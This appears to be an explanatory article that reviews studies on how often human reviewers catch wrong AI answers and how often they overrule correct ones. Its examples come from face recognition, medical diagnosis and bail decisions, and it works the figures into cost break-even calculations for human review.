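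The researchers turned each judge's answer, whether from a neuroscientist or a model, into a number that is positive for one abstract and negative for the other, with the judge's confidence as its size. They then multiplied each number by a weight fitted to that judge's past answers and added the results. A neuroscientist who disagrees with a model therefore overrules it only if the neuroscientist's weighted confidence is larger. Adding a neuroscientist improved every combination of models, and helped a single model more than adding another model did. When the researchers gave every answer the same confidence, adding a neuroscientist no longer reliably helped.

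The neuroscientists' errors were the same in both versions of the test, so the difference in results came from the confidence ratings. But Yáñez and colleagues chose models that were not the best at this task, because they thought a far superior AI might leave people with little to add. On the blurred images, confidence did not matter to their formula, since the networks were highly confident about nearly everything.

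The AI's confidence can also be used to choose which cases to give to people. In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, accepting GPT-4o's confident answers and sending people the rest gave the right answer on 74.9% of statements, 1.6 percentage points more than the AI alone. A statistical model that used both the AI's and the participant's probabilities for every statement would have reached only 75.3%, so most of the available gain came from knowing when the AI was unsure. Participants who could not see the AI's predictions also did slightly better on statements where it was confident, which means the statements sent to people were slightly harder for them too.

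In *Unlocking the power of partnership*, Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025) studied how much less accurate than a face recognition algorithm a person can be and still help. In their main test, 73 people, from students to forensic examiners, rated how likely it was that each of 84 pairs of photographs showed the same person. The researchers averaged each person's ratings with an algorithm's scores. They measured accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen same-person pair gets a higher score than a randomly chosen different-person pair, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

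The algorithm alone scored 0.947. People who scored as low as 0.855 on their own could still improve on the algorithm's score when paired with it, but most of those below 0.855 made the result worse. Pairing everyone with the algorithm raised the average to 0.962, but about a quarter of the pairs did worse than the algorithm alone. Leaving out the weakest people raised the average further, to 0.969. In a second test, with different photographs and a different algorithm, people could score up to 0.188 below the algorithm and still help, compared with 0.092 in the first test. Phillips and colleagues chose each cut-off to suit the people they had already tested, so it might work less well for a new group.

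In the studies by Steyvers, Yáñez and Phillips, people answered without seeing the AI's answer, and a formula then combined the two. A reviewer sees the AI's answer and has to weigh it against their own judgment. In *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022), participants saw the decisions of a simulated face recognition system and then made the final decision themselves. They never became as accurate as the system alone. In one version, the system erred only on pairs that more than 89% of people judge correctly, so its errors overlapped very little with people's. Participants still often failed to correct those errors, and they overruled many of the system's correct decisions.

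One possible reason is that people count the same evidence twice. A doctor sees a worrying blood test, then reads an AI assessment that already takes the test into account, and treats the two as separate grounds for concern. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, work out the consequences for people who always make this mistake. The results depend on how much of the AI's information the person already has:

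- When they share little, a person with a weak AI does better than either alone, until the AI becomes good enough to do better by itself.
- When they share a moderate amount, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse. A stronger one helps, and a stronger one still does better alone.
- When they share a lot, the person with the AI is never the best option. The person should decide alone while the AI is weak, and the AI should decide alone once it is strong.

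In all three cases, the AI alone eventually does better than the AI with a reviewer if it keeps improving and people don't get better at using it. This is a result about a model of human behaviour, so a hospital can't use it to predict when that point will come. But it suggests that training reviewers to ask what the AI has already taken into account could keep review worthwhile for longer.

### Whether the remaining errors are harder to see

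In the 10,000-case example, the reviewer can still spot 85% of the errors when a better AI makes fewer of them. In practice, the remaining errors may be harder to spot. A face recognition algorithm gives each pair of photographs a similarity score and declares a match if the score is above a threshold. Raising the threshold removes false matches between people who look only roughly alike but leaves those between people who look very similar, and a human reviewer will probably struggle with the same pairs.

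In *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (2022), Barragan, Howard and colleagues predicted that false matches from strictly configured algorithms would be rare and much harder for people to detect. They expected people to be better at catching missed matches, which often have a visible cause such as a face mask or an injury.

Four years later, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) tested the prediction about false matches in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*. They ran four commercial algorithms on nearly nine million comparisons between photographs of 2,087 people. At every setting they used, each algorithm missed at most about 1% of true matches. For each algorithm, they found the thresholds at which it would wrongly match one in 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million pairs of different people. The four thresholds mark out three levels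 of strictness.

From each level, the researchers took the three pairs of different people that the algorithm scored as most alike, with one substitution to avoid repeating a face. They added three pairs in which both photographs showed the same person. Each of 801 volunteers, untrained for the task, judged the 12 pairs from one algorithm on a seven-point scale from certainly different to certainly the same. The researchers counted "not sure" as different. The volunteers had no time limit and did not see the algorithm's result.

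| Strictness | Algorithm's false match rate | False matches that reviewers accepted | Catch rate (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loosest | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 8.5% | 91.5% |
| Middle | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | about 10% | about 90% |
| Strictest | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000,000 | 21% | 79% |

The middle figures follow from the sensitivity scores that Edakoth and colleagues report. As predicted, reviewers got worse as the setting became stricter, but nearly all of the decline came at the strictest level. Even there, untrained people caught about four in five false matches.

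The reviewers also rejected a third of the true matches. If they did the same in use (f = 33%), and a wrong rejection did as much harm as a wrong acceptance, review would reduce the harm from errors only if more than about a quarter of the algorithm's declared matches were false. At a border, a wrongly rejected traveller may only have to go through a second check, so the harm from a wrong rejection (H) is probably much smaller than the harm from a wrong acceptance (L), and review could reduce harm at a lower error rate.

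Reviewers also caught more of the mistakes from some algorithms than from others. At the strictest level, they accepted about 17% of the false matches from two algorithms, and about 24% and 29% of those from the other two. The algorithms were about equally accurate, so an organisation that plans to rely on human review might benefit from testing which one makes mistakes that people can see. But each algorithm contributed only three false matches at that level, and a different three might have changed the algorithms' order, however many people judged them.

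These rates may not apply to real checkpoints, for several reasons. The researchers chose the most similar false matches at each level, so reviewers would probably catch more of the typical ones. They also chose true matches with low similarity scores, which may have inflated f. Nine of every 12 pairs showed different people, which may have encouraged reviewers to answer "different" and so raised both c and f. At a real checkpoint, false matches are rare, and reviewers may stop looking for them. Real reviewers also often know that the algorithm has declared a match, and they often work with worse photographs. The comparison between levels is more reliable than the rates, because the same people judged pairs from all three levels.

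Using a stricter threshold also differs from improving the algorithm. Edakoth and colleagues cite earlier work in which newer algorithms made human review harder. But an algorithm could improve by using features that people ignore, and some of its remaining errors might then be obvious to a person.

Suppose that an AI's error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, and that the reviewer's catch rate falls from 91.5% to 79% as the errors become harder to see. For every 100,000 outputs, the number of errors falls from 1,000 to 100. The number the reviewer catches falls from 915 to 79, and the number missed falls from 85 to 21.

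| | e = 1%, c = 91.5% | e = 0.1%, c = 79% |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors before review | 1,000 | 100 |
| Errors caught | 915 | 79 |
| Escaped errors | 85 | 21 |

Escaped errors fall by three quarters, even though reviewers miss a larger share of errors. The catch rate would have to fall to 15% for harder errors to cancel the benefit of the better AI.

The lawyer now catches one error in every 1,266 reviews, down from one in every 109. If each escaped error costs $20,000, as in the memo example, the losses prevented fall from $183 per review to about $16, while the lawyer's time still costs $150. If the errors had stayed as easy to spot as before, each review would have prevented about $18 in losses, so nearly all of the fall comes from errors being rarer rather than harder to spot.

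## How often reviewers catch wrong AI answers

The volunteers who caught about four in five false face matches had not seen the algorithm's answer. Most reviewers do see the AI's answer, and some accept it when it is wrong. In medical studies, doctors who knew the AI's answer caught between about 20% and 65% of its wrong diagnoses, scores and classifications. Little of the evidence covers other professions.

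### How researchers measure the catch rate

To measure the catch rate, c, researchers need wrong AI answers. They can plant errors by showing doctors an altered or invented AI answer on some cases, or they can use the errors a real system makes. Planting gives researchers as many errors as they need for a precise estimate, but planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. A good system makes few errors, so studies that rely on real errors give imprecise estimates.

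A catch is a right final answer on a case that the AI got wrong. When the catch rate c is low, the AI may have misled the doctors, or they may have been going to get those cases wrong anyway. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) separated these two explanations. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 consultations with simulated patients while an AI assistant made its own diagnoses, which it displayed in only some of the consultations. When the assistant was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched its suggestion 56% of the time if the suggestion was displayed and 39% of the time if it was hidden. The display therefore accounts for about 17 of the 56 percentage points, and with so few cases that difference could be due to chance.

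Another method is to have doctors answer first, then show them the AI's answer and let them change their minds. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) did this with 46 physicians working in dermatology. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions before and after seeing the answer and sources given by an AI system called CORA. The errors were CORA's own rather than planted. The published counts imply that CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, or 12.5%. In 48 of those 92 decisions the physician started with the right answer, and in 31 of the 48 they kept it. In the other 44 the physician started with a wrong answer and never switched to the right one, so the catch rate c was 31 in 92, or 34%.

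When nobody who starts out wrong ends up right, as here, the catch rate is a product of two shares:

c = (share of the AI's errors that the reviewer would get right alone) × (share of those on which the reviewer keeps the right answer)

For these physicians, that is 52% × 65% = 34%. The first share is lower when reviewers and the AI tend to get the same questions wrong. The physicians got 71% of all the questions right unaided, but only 52% of those CORA got wrong, so CORA's errors tended to fall on questions that they also found hard. Automation bias, the tendency to defer to the AI's answer, lowers the second share.

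The number of possible answers also affects how many errors reviewers catch. A doctor who guesses will catch half the errors if a scan can only be normal or abnormal, but very few if there are dozens of possible diagnoses.

### Automation bias

In 1996 the psychologists Mosier and Skitka described automation bias as using a machine's output as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information-seeking and processing". A radiologist who reads "suspicious" beside a scan may search the image less thoroughly, or may search it just as thoroughly but mistake a harmless shadow for a tumour. A doctor may also reach the right answer and then abandon it, as happened in 17 of the 48 decisions above.

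Deferring to an AI is sometimes the right choice. A doctor who is less accurate than the AI and can't tell which of its answers are wrong will make the fewest errors by accepting all of them, so c will be zero. Deferring is biased only when the reviewer sets aside good evidence against the AI's answer.

The best-known measurement comes from *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which predates the current generation of AI. In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each mammogram. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

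| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong (c) |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Wrong suggestions probably lowered scores by less than the gap between the columns, since right suggestions may have raised the scores in the middle column. But the right-hand column still shows how often radiologists caught the errors, whatever the reason, and even very experienced ones missed more than half.

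*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) compared reviewers' readings with and without AI. Nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI markings, some of which flagged harmless features as aneurysms. Inexperienced readers called the falsely flagged scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The figure for moderately experienced readers fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it was 19 both times. Experience seems to protect reviewers from AI errors more reliably than anything else in this literature. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* likewise found that experts and more self-confident clinicians were less likely to follow wrong advice.

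### When a reliable AI starts to fail

A hospital might accept a modest catch rate on isolated errors if its doctors could tell when a system had broken down. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether people notice such a breakdown. Their 48 German-speaking participants, 18 of them final-year medical students, each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI. Participants learned beforehand that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. The researchers had edited its recommendations so that 90% were right in the first block of ten recordings, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and none in the fourth. In the last block they also paired each sound with the visual trace of a different recording, as a further sign of malfunction.

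In the first block, participants were right 81% of the time, less often than the AI. In the last block, every AI recommendation was wrong, and participants caught the error 58% of the time. Guessing at random would have caught 50%. A participant who realised that the AI was now always wrong could have scored 100% by giving the opposite answer each time.

After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants mentioned unprompted that the system had become less reliable, and 18 said so when asked directly. Their average trust in the system fell only slightly, from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale.

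Half of the participants classified each sound before they saw the AI's recommendation. Their first answers stayed as accurate throughout, but their confidence in those answers fell, and it began to fall before their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants who kept disagreeing with the AI came to doubt themselves rather than the AI. Reviewers who react that way at work are unlikely to report a fault in the AI.

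Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) found in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* that doctors mostly don't correct their view of an AI after seeing how the patients it assessed fare. In their first experiment, 105 physicians treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and half not very sensitive. The labels were uninformative, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians learned each patient's outcome immediately after deciding whether to treat.

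Physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and to 56% of the others. They then rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the right answer was 50 for both. In a second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians rated its effectiveness at 68 for one group and 47 for the other. In the first experiment, neither the physicians' attitudes to AI nor how reliable they thought this AI was made a significant difference to how often they gave the drug.

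The physicians also saw less evidence because they followed the labels. The average physician treated 89% of the 30 patients in the highly sensitive group, leaving only about three untreated, too few to show how many would have recovered anyway. A reviewer who accepts nearly everything similarly seldom finds out what would have happened otherwise. But the physicians could have noticed that treated patients in both groups recovered at the same rate. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that trusting a classification may be reasonable when the disease is unfamiliar and no other information is available, so the effect could be smaller for diseases that doctors know well.

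### Forming a view first

The most popular remedy is to have reviewers commit to an answer before they see the AI's. This did not help in the heart-sound trial. In the last block, participants who answered first caught 52% of the errors, while those who saw the AI's recommendation first caught 65%. With 24 people in each group, this gap could be due to chance, so the trial is stronger evidence that the remedy did not help than that it did harm.

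The dermatology physicians also answered before seeing the AI's answer, and their catch rate was 34%. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues that tried the AI's opinion both first and second. Both orders gave better results than conventional resources, but people working with the AI did not reliably do better than the AI alone.

A reviewer who answers before seeing the AI's answer must still choose between the two, and has good reason to pick the AI's if they believe it is 96% accurate. Answering first also takes longer, which raises the review cost, k. It may still be worth doing to keep doctors' diagnostic skills in practice, as Schlicker and colleagues point out.

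### Explanations, citations and warnings

Reviewers might recognise bad reasons if they could see why an AI gave its answer. Sarah Jabbour of the University of Michigan and her colleagues tested this on 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states. The clinicians judged the cause of patients' breathing failure in two cases without AI, then in three with a standard AI model and three with a systematically biased one, according to Physician's Weekly. The Hospitalist reports that 226 of them also received explanations of the predictions, while the other 231 did not.

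The standard model with explanations raised clinicians' accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over the unaided baseline. Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that the biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points and that explanations did not reverse the drop. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* says those explanations highlighted the model's use of irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The 11.3-point drop is a change from the unaided score, not the share of wrong AI answers that clinicians caught. It does suggest that most clinicians who would have been right alone stayed right, a milder result than the mammography experiment's.

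Language models explain themselves in fluent prose, which might be easier to check than a highlighted image. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases, most of them with advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats. When GPT-4 was wrong, the radiologists repeated its diagnosis this often:

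| Format of the advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed |
|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 25–31% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 30% |
| A ranked list of five diagnoses (top answer) | 65% | 63–80% |

Overall accuracy was 7.2 points higher among radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning than among those who saw the plain diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists find errors. But both groups followed wrong diagnoses about equally often, so the gain may have come mainly from accepting more of the right ones. GPT-4 made only four to seven errors in each format, and not on identical cases, so the differences between rows are uncertain. The ranked list did worst, perhaps because it looks like the differential diagnosis a careful doctor would write. The percentages are also only an upper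 bound on c, since a radiologist who rejected GPT-4's diagnosis could still write another wrong one.

Citations made the largest difference. When CORA was wrong and physicians had started with the right answer, they kept it in 23 of 25 decisions if none of CORA's sources seemed to support its answer, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. The sources were real guidelines and textbook passages, often on the right disease but without the fact that would settle the question. Invented sources raise a separate problem because reviewers may not look them up. The numbers are small. Physicians also judged the sources after seeing CORA's answer, so some may have rated a source as supportive because they were already doubting their own answer.

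Training reviewers has had mixed results. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. That group named the right top diagnosis in 76.1% of cases, against 90.5% for the group whose recommendations had no planted errors. If the two groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the first group correctly diagnosed about 62% of the altered ones, or 54% using the trial's adjusted difference. Both figures may overstate how often physicians caught the errors, because only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT,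 according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The rest may have got cases right without reading the planted errors.

A simpler option is to change how the AI's record is described. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, people judged whether simple images had more dark or light cells. On the hardest images, where the AI's advice misled people, the error rate was 13% among those told that the AI was "20% wrong", 20% among those told that it was "80% correct", and 29% among those told nothing. The warning did not affect people's answers when the AI was right. It is unclear whether this would work on radiologists, whose cases are much harder to judge by eye.

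A reviewer who sees the mistake may still not act on it. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists gave breast images a suspicion category and then recommended what to do next. When the AI's risk estimate was wrong, their recommendation still followed it in 19.4% of the cases they had categorised correctly. A hospital that measured c by the category alone would therefore overestimate it.

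### Laboratory errors and real ones

These experiments are artificial, and Sánchez (2026) treats simulated reading experiments only as a source of hypotheses in *Augmentation or erosion?*. Suggestions were wrong 30% of the time in the mammography experiment, half the time for one group in the ChatGPT trial, and all the time in the last block of heart sounds. Few hospitals would keep a system that was wrong this often, so the results may not apply to a good one.

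They may, however, overstate how often reviewers catch errors. People tend to check less when errors are rare, and someone who sees a wrong answer every few cases has more reason to be suspicious than someone who sees one a month. Planted errors can also raise measured catch rates, because researchers can put them in cases of ordinary difficulty, whereas a real system tends to fail on hard ones. The dermatology physicians were right unaided on 71% of all questions, but on only 52% of those that CORA got wrong. If CORA's errors had been spread evenly over the questions, and the physicians had kept their right answers at the same rate, c would have been about 46% instead of 34%.

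Other features of the laboratory studies make wrong answers harder to catch. Participants in the heart-sound study had no patient to examine and no vital signs, and more than a third had not yet qualified. The physicians in the dermatology study were told not to consult books or colleagues. A doctor on a ward can order another test and knows that a wrong answer could harm the patient, but may also be tired and short of time.

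Field evidence is scarce. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) describes a study of 16 primary-care clinics in Kenya that used a language model for advice. Expert reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 visits, or 7.8%, and 67 of them reached the final notes. The clinicians kept out the other 48, or about 42%. This is a rough catch rate, since a clinician may omit a recommendation without recognising it as harmful, or without finding the right treatment. Still, it falls within the laboratory range, and the error rate was one that a real clinic had accepted.

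In routine work where errors are rare and reviewers have nothing to check the answer against, they probably catch a smaller share of errors than in laboratory studies. They may catch a larger share when they can quickly look up the facts.

### What catch rates to put in the formula

| Task | Reviewers | AI errors | Catch rate (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating mammograms | 27 radiologists | Planted, in 30% of cases | 20%, 25% and 46%, by experience |
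| Answering dermatology questions | 46 physicians | The AI's own, in 12.5% of decisions | 34% |
| Advising patients in Kenyan clinics | Clinicians at work | The AI's own, harmful advice in 7.8% of visits | About 42% |
| Diagnosing written cases | 22 AI-trained physicians | Planted, in half of cases | About 54–62% |
| Classifying heart sounds, last block | 48 physicians and final-year students | Planted, in every case | 52% or 65%, by order of answering |

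Other results fall in the same range. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 40% of the time when the AI was wrong. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a sample made up mostly of nurses accepted half of the wrong recommendations, even though they reported trusting them less than the correct ones. The same paper contrasts this with an earlier study of 223 dermatologists, who relied little on AI advice, so some specialists reading familiar images may well catch wrong answers more often than this range suggests.

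A c of 20% to 65% is therefore a fair starting range for judgements that the reviewer can't easily verify. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review by Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), reports that people defer more when an answer is harder to corroborate. The 70% assumed in the memo example may not be too high for a deadline that a lawyer can check against the statute, but it looks optimistic for a memo whose conclusion depends on how a court would weigh the facts.

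Keeping the other numbers from that example ($20,000 lost per escaped error, $150 per review, and 2% of correct memos spoiled at $1,000 each), the two ends of the range give:

- c = 65%: break-even error rate = 170 / 13,020, or about 1.3%
- c = 20%: break-even error rate = 170 / 4,020, or about 4.2%

If the AI gets 3% of memos wrong, each review gains the firm about $221 at the higher catch rate and loses it about $49 at the lower one. At that error rate, a firm can't tell whether review is worth the money until it measures what share of errors its own lawyers catch.

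## How often reviewers overrule correct AI answers

The false override rate, f, matters more as the AI improves, because more of its outputs are correct and a reviewer can spoil those but not improve them. The memo example assumed that lawyers spoil 2% of correct memos. In the few studies that allow a reasonably narrow estimate, people spoiled roughly 10% to 20% of correct answers. But some reviewers' overrides help, because they know things the AI doesn't.

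### The broken-leg argument

*Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), by the psychologist Paul Meehl, compared clinicians' predictions with those of formulas and described a case in which a person should overrule the formula. Suppose a formula based on a professor's habits gives a 90% chance that he will go to the cinema tonight. Someone who knows that he broke his leg this morning should ignore that prediction. The formula leaves out broken legs because they are too rare to matter in the data, but a broken leg is easy to verify and almost certain to keep him at home.

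Few facts are decisive enough to justify overruling a formula, and Meehl worried that people see such "broken legs" far too often. A clinician might set the formula aside because of a patient's manner or one odd remark. Evidence on unaided judgement supports his worry. Rufus Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes Meehl's 1996 preface, which cites an analysis of 136 studies in which clinicians beat the formula no more than 5% of the time. Those studies compared clinicians with formulas, though, and did not test what happens when a clinician can overrule one.

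The lower the AI's error rate e, the stronger the evidence a reviewer needs to overrule it. If there are two possible answers and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, a fact justifies overruling the AI only if it is more than (1 − e)/e times as likely to turn up when the AI is wrong as when it is right. That ratio is 9 when e is 10% and 99 when e is 1%. It is also the threshold for c/f when only accuracy counts.

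A lawyer who finds that parliament has repealed the statute in the memo has enough evidence to overrule the AI, however low its error rate. A feeling that the deadline looks too short is weaker evidence. Suppose the lawyer gets that feeling for half of wrong deadlines and one in twenty right ones. The feeling is then 10 times as likely when the deadline is wrong, which is enough to overrule an AI that is wrong 10% of the time. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, the deadline is still about 91% likely to be right, and the lawyer should look it up rather than change it.

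The required ratio also depends on how much damage each kind of mistake does. In the memo example, a needlessly early deadline does a twentieth of the damage of a missed one, so multiplying the ratio by H/L lowers it to about 5 at e = 1%. If there were no way to look up the date, the lawyer would be right to act on the feeling and choose the earlier date.

### Bail judges who overrule a risk score

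*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compares bail judges' overrides with what happened afterwards. It covers 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city, who decided 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020. A simple points system used facts such as age and past convictions to predict whether each defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again before trial, then recommended release or detention. The judge saw the scores and the recommendation and made the decision, usually before speaking to the defendant. Judges overruled 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

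That 18% is not f, because some overrides are right and a judge may agree with the algorithm about who is risky but want to release fewer people. To remove differences in caution, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 85% of defendants, they asked how many would have missed court or been arrested if the algorithm had released the 85% with the lowest risk scores.

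Nobody can observe how a detained defendant would have behaved if released. But the court assigned judges to cases roughly at random within each shift, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the share of released defendants who got into trouble, and extended the trend to a release rate of 100%. This gave an estimate of the share of all defendants who would get into trouble if released, including those whom most judges detained. They repeated this for defendants below each risk score.

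The judges' decisions led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than the algorithm's would have, an increase of about 15%. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than a judge who released the same share of defendants at random. Of the defendants whom judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7% if everyone had been released. That difference is within the margin of error, but if the judges had been detaining the right people, the rate among released defendants should have been clearly lower than the rate for all defendants.

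The published averages also give a rough estimate of f. Of every 1,000 defendants whom the algorithm recommended for release, about 138 would have got into trouble and 862 would not. The judges detained 12% of the 1,000. If they chose no better than at random, they would have detained about 17 of the 138 and 103 of the 862, so c and f would both be about 12%.

These false overrides were expensive. Angelova and colleagues estimate that following the algorithm at the judges' own release rates would prevent about 300 offences a year, saving $2.8 million, or about $9,000 per offence. Releasing everyone would free about 1,950 more people a year, who would gain $58 million in earnings and benefits, or about $30,000 per person. On those figures, H is about three times L, the reverse of the memo example.

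Judges' override rates also depend on who will be blamed for a bad outcome. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow detention recommendations just before the vote, with little change in defendants' misconduct. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright) used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in only some cases. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases, perhaps because the judge would be blamed less if the defendant reoffended. An organisation can therefore probably lower its override rate by changing who is held responsible for bad outcomes, but its decisions won't necessarily become more accurate.

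### When overrides help

About 10% of the bail judges did better than the algorithm. This was not just luck, since judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second (a correlation of 0.64, after allowing for noise). The better judges overruled the algorithm no less often than the others, and for defendants with similar records and scores. Experience, sex, race, party and legal training did not predict which judges did better. Only a past career in law enforcement did, and judges with that background were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

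The better and weaker judges differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. Angelova and colleagues showed this by training a second algorithm to imitate the judges' decisions using only the information that the original algorithm had. The better judges were more accurate than their imitations, so the extra information must have helped them. The weaker judges were less accurate than theirs and would have done better if they had ignored the extra information.

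In a survey about setting money bail, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could pay, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. In their decisions, weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address and too little to warning signs that pretrial staff had noted, such as a threat to a witness. They also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after a case in which another defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. This is a mistaken reason to overrule a prediction, since one defendant's arrest is almost no evidence about the next defendant.

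Doctors may also have good private reasons to depart from standard advice. Angelova and colleagues cite Finkelstein and co-authors, who found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do, perhaps because they know more. They also cite an experiment in which AI predictions made radiologists more accurate only when the radiologists also had contextual information. In other studies they cite, however, hiring managers who often overruled a test's recommendations made worse hires, and most departures from guidelines for an irregular heartbeat had no measurable justification in how patients respond to treatment.

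A reviewer may also recognise a case that the AI was not built for. Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, argue that models trained on large populations do well on common presentations and fail on rare ones. For example, software for reading wrist X-rays can raise many false alarms on children because their bones have growth plates. A radiologist who knows that the patient is nine years old has good reason to doubt those alarms, because the patient's age is certain and bears directly on whether the software works. Toma and Yusupov suggest a second algorithm to flag patients unlike those in the training data. They do not measure how well doctors spot such cases, and general-purpose models trained on far more varied material may have fewer gaps of this kind.

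The case for letting people overrule an AI is strongest when they can name a fact, verify it, and show that the AI did not have it. Even then, a firm can often do better by giving the AI the fact and running it again.

### Ignoring advice and overruling an answer

Some of the best-known evidence on doctors and AI does not measure f. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six difficult cases. Half could use GPT-4 in addition to their usual reference sources. Graders marked the reasoning, the diagnosis and the proposed next steps. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, and after adjustment it scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

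The physicians typed their own questions into a chatbot, whereas the researchers had refined the instructions that produced the 92%, so many physicians may never have seen an answer that good. As Sánchez points out, the trial did not test whether the physicians did worse than the AI because of poor prompting, attachment to a first impression or dismissal of correct suggestions, and only the last of these resembles a false override.

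*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a follow-up trial that used the same cases and was closer to human review of AI answers. Seventy physicians pasted each case into a customised GPT-4, which replied with a full analysis. Physicians who saw that analysis before answering scored 85%. Those who answered first and then revised scored 82%, up from 75% before they saw it. The AI alone scored 87% or 90% (the paper gives both figures), which was not significantly higher. Most of the gap from the earlier trial disappeared once physicians reliably received the whole answer. This suggests that physicians in the earlier trial had failed to get the AI's best work more often than they had overruled it.

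Physicians change their minds when they can compare their answer with another. Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, showed 50 physicians a video of a patient with chest pain and let them revise their decisions after consulting GPT-4. The physicians' accuracy rose by about 18 percentage points. But GPT-4 had an advantage, because the written case summary it was given stated a subtle finding that the physicians had to spot on a heart tracing.

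Radiologists seem less willing to follow AI advice. Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* describes a study of hundreds of radiologists in which access to an AI did not improve their performance on average, even though the AI alone outperformed about three quarters of them. They shifted towards its predictions, but too little to get the full benefit. In review, giving the AI's answers too little weight also leads people to replace correct answers with wrong ones.

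### Studies in which people made the AI's answers worse

*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) reports a lie-detection experiment in which 373 members of the public each judged ten written statements about events such as car accidents and operations. Each statement came with a verdict, on a scale from certainly a lie to certainly true, which participants could accept or change. The researchers had invented the verdicts but presented them as an AI's. The verdicts were right 89% of the time for one group and 54% of the time for the other, and each group knew its figure.

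Given a randomly chosen true statement and a randomly chosen lie, the better AI rated the true one as more truthful 90% of the time. Participants who had just seen its verdicts did so 76% of the time. With the weaker AI, participants scored 57% and the AI scored 54%, a difference that could be due to chance.

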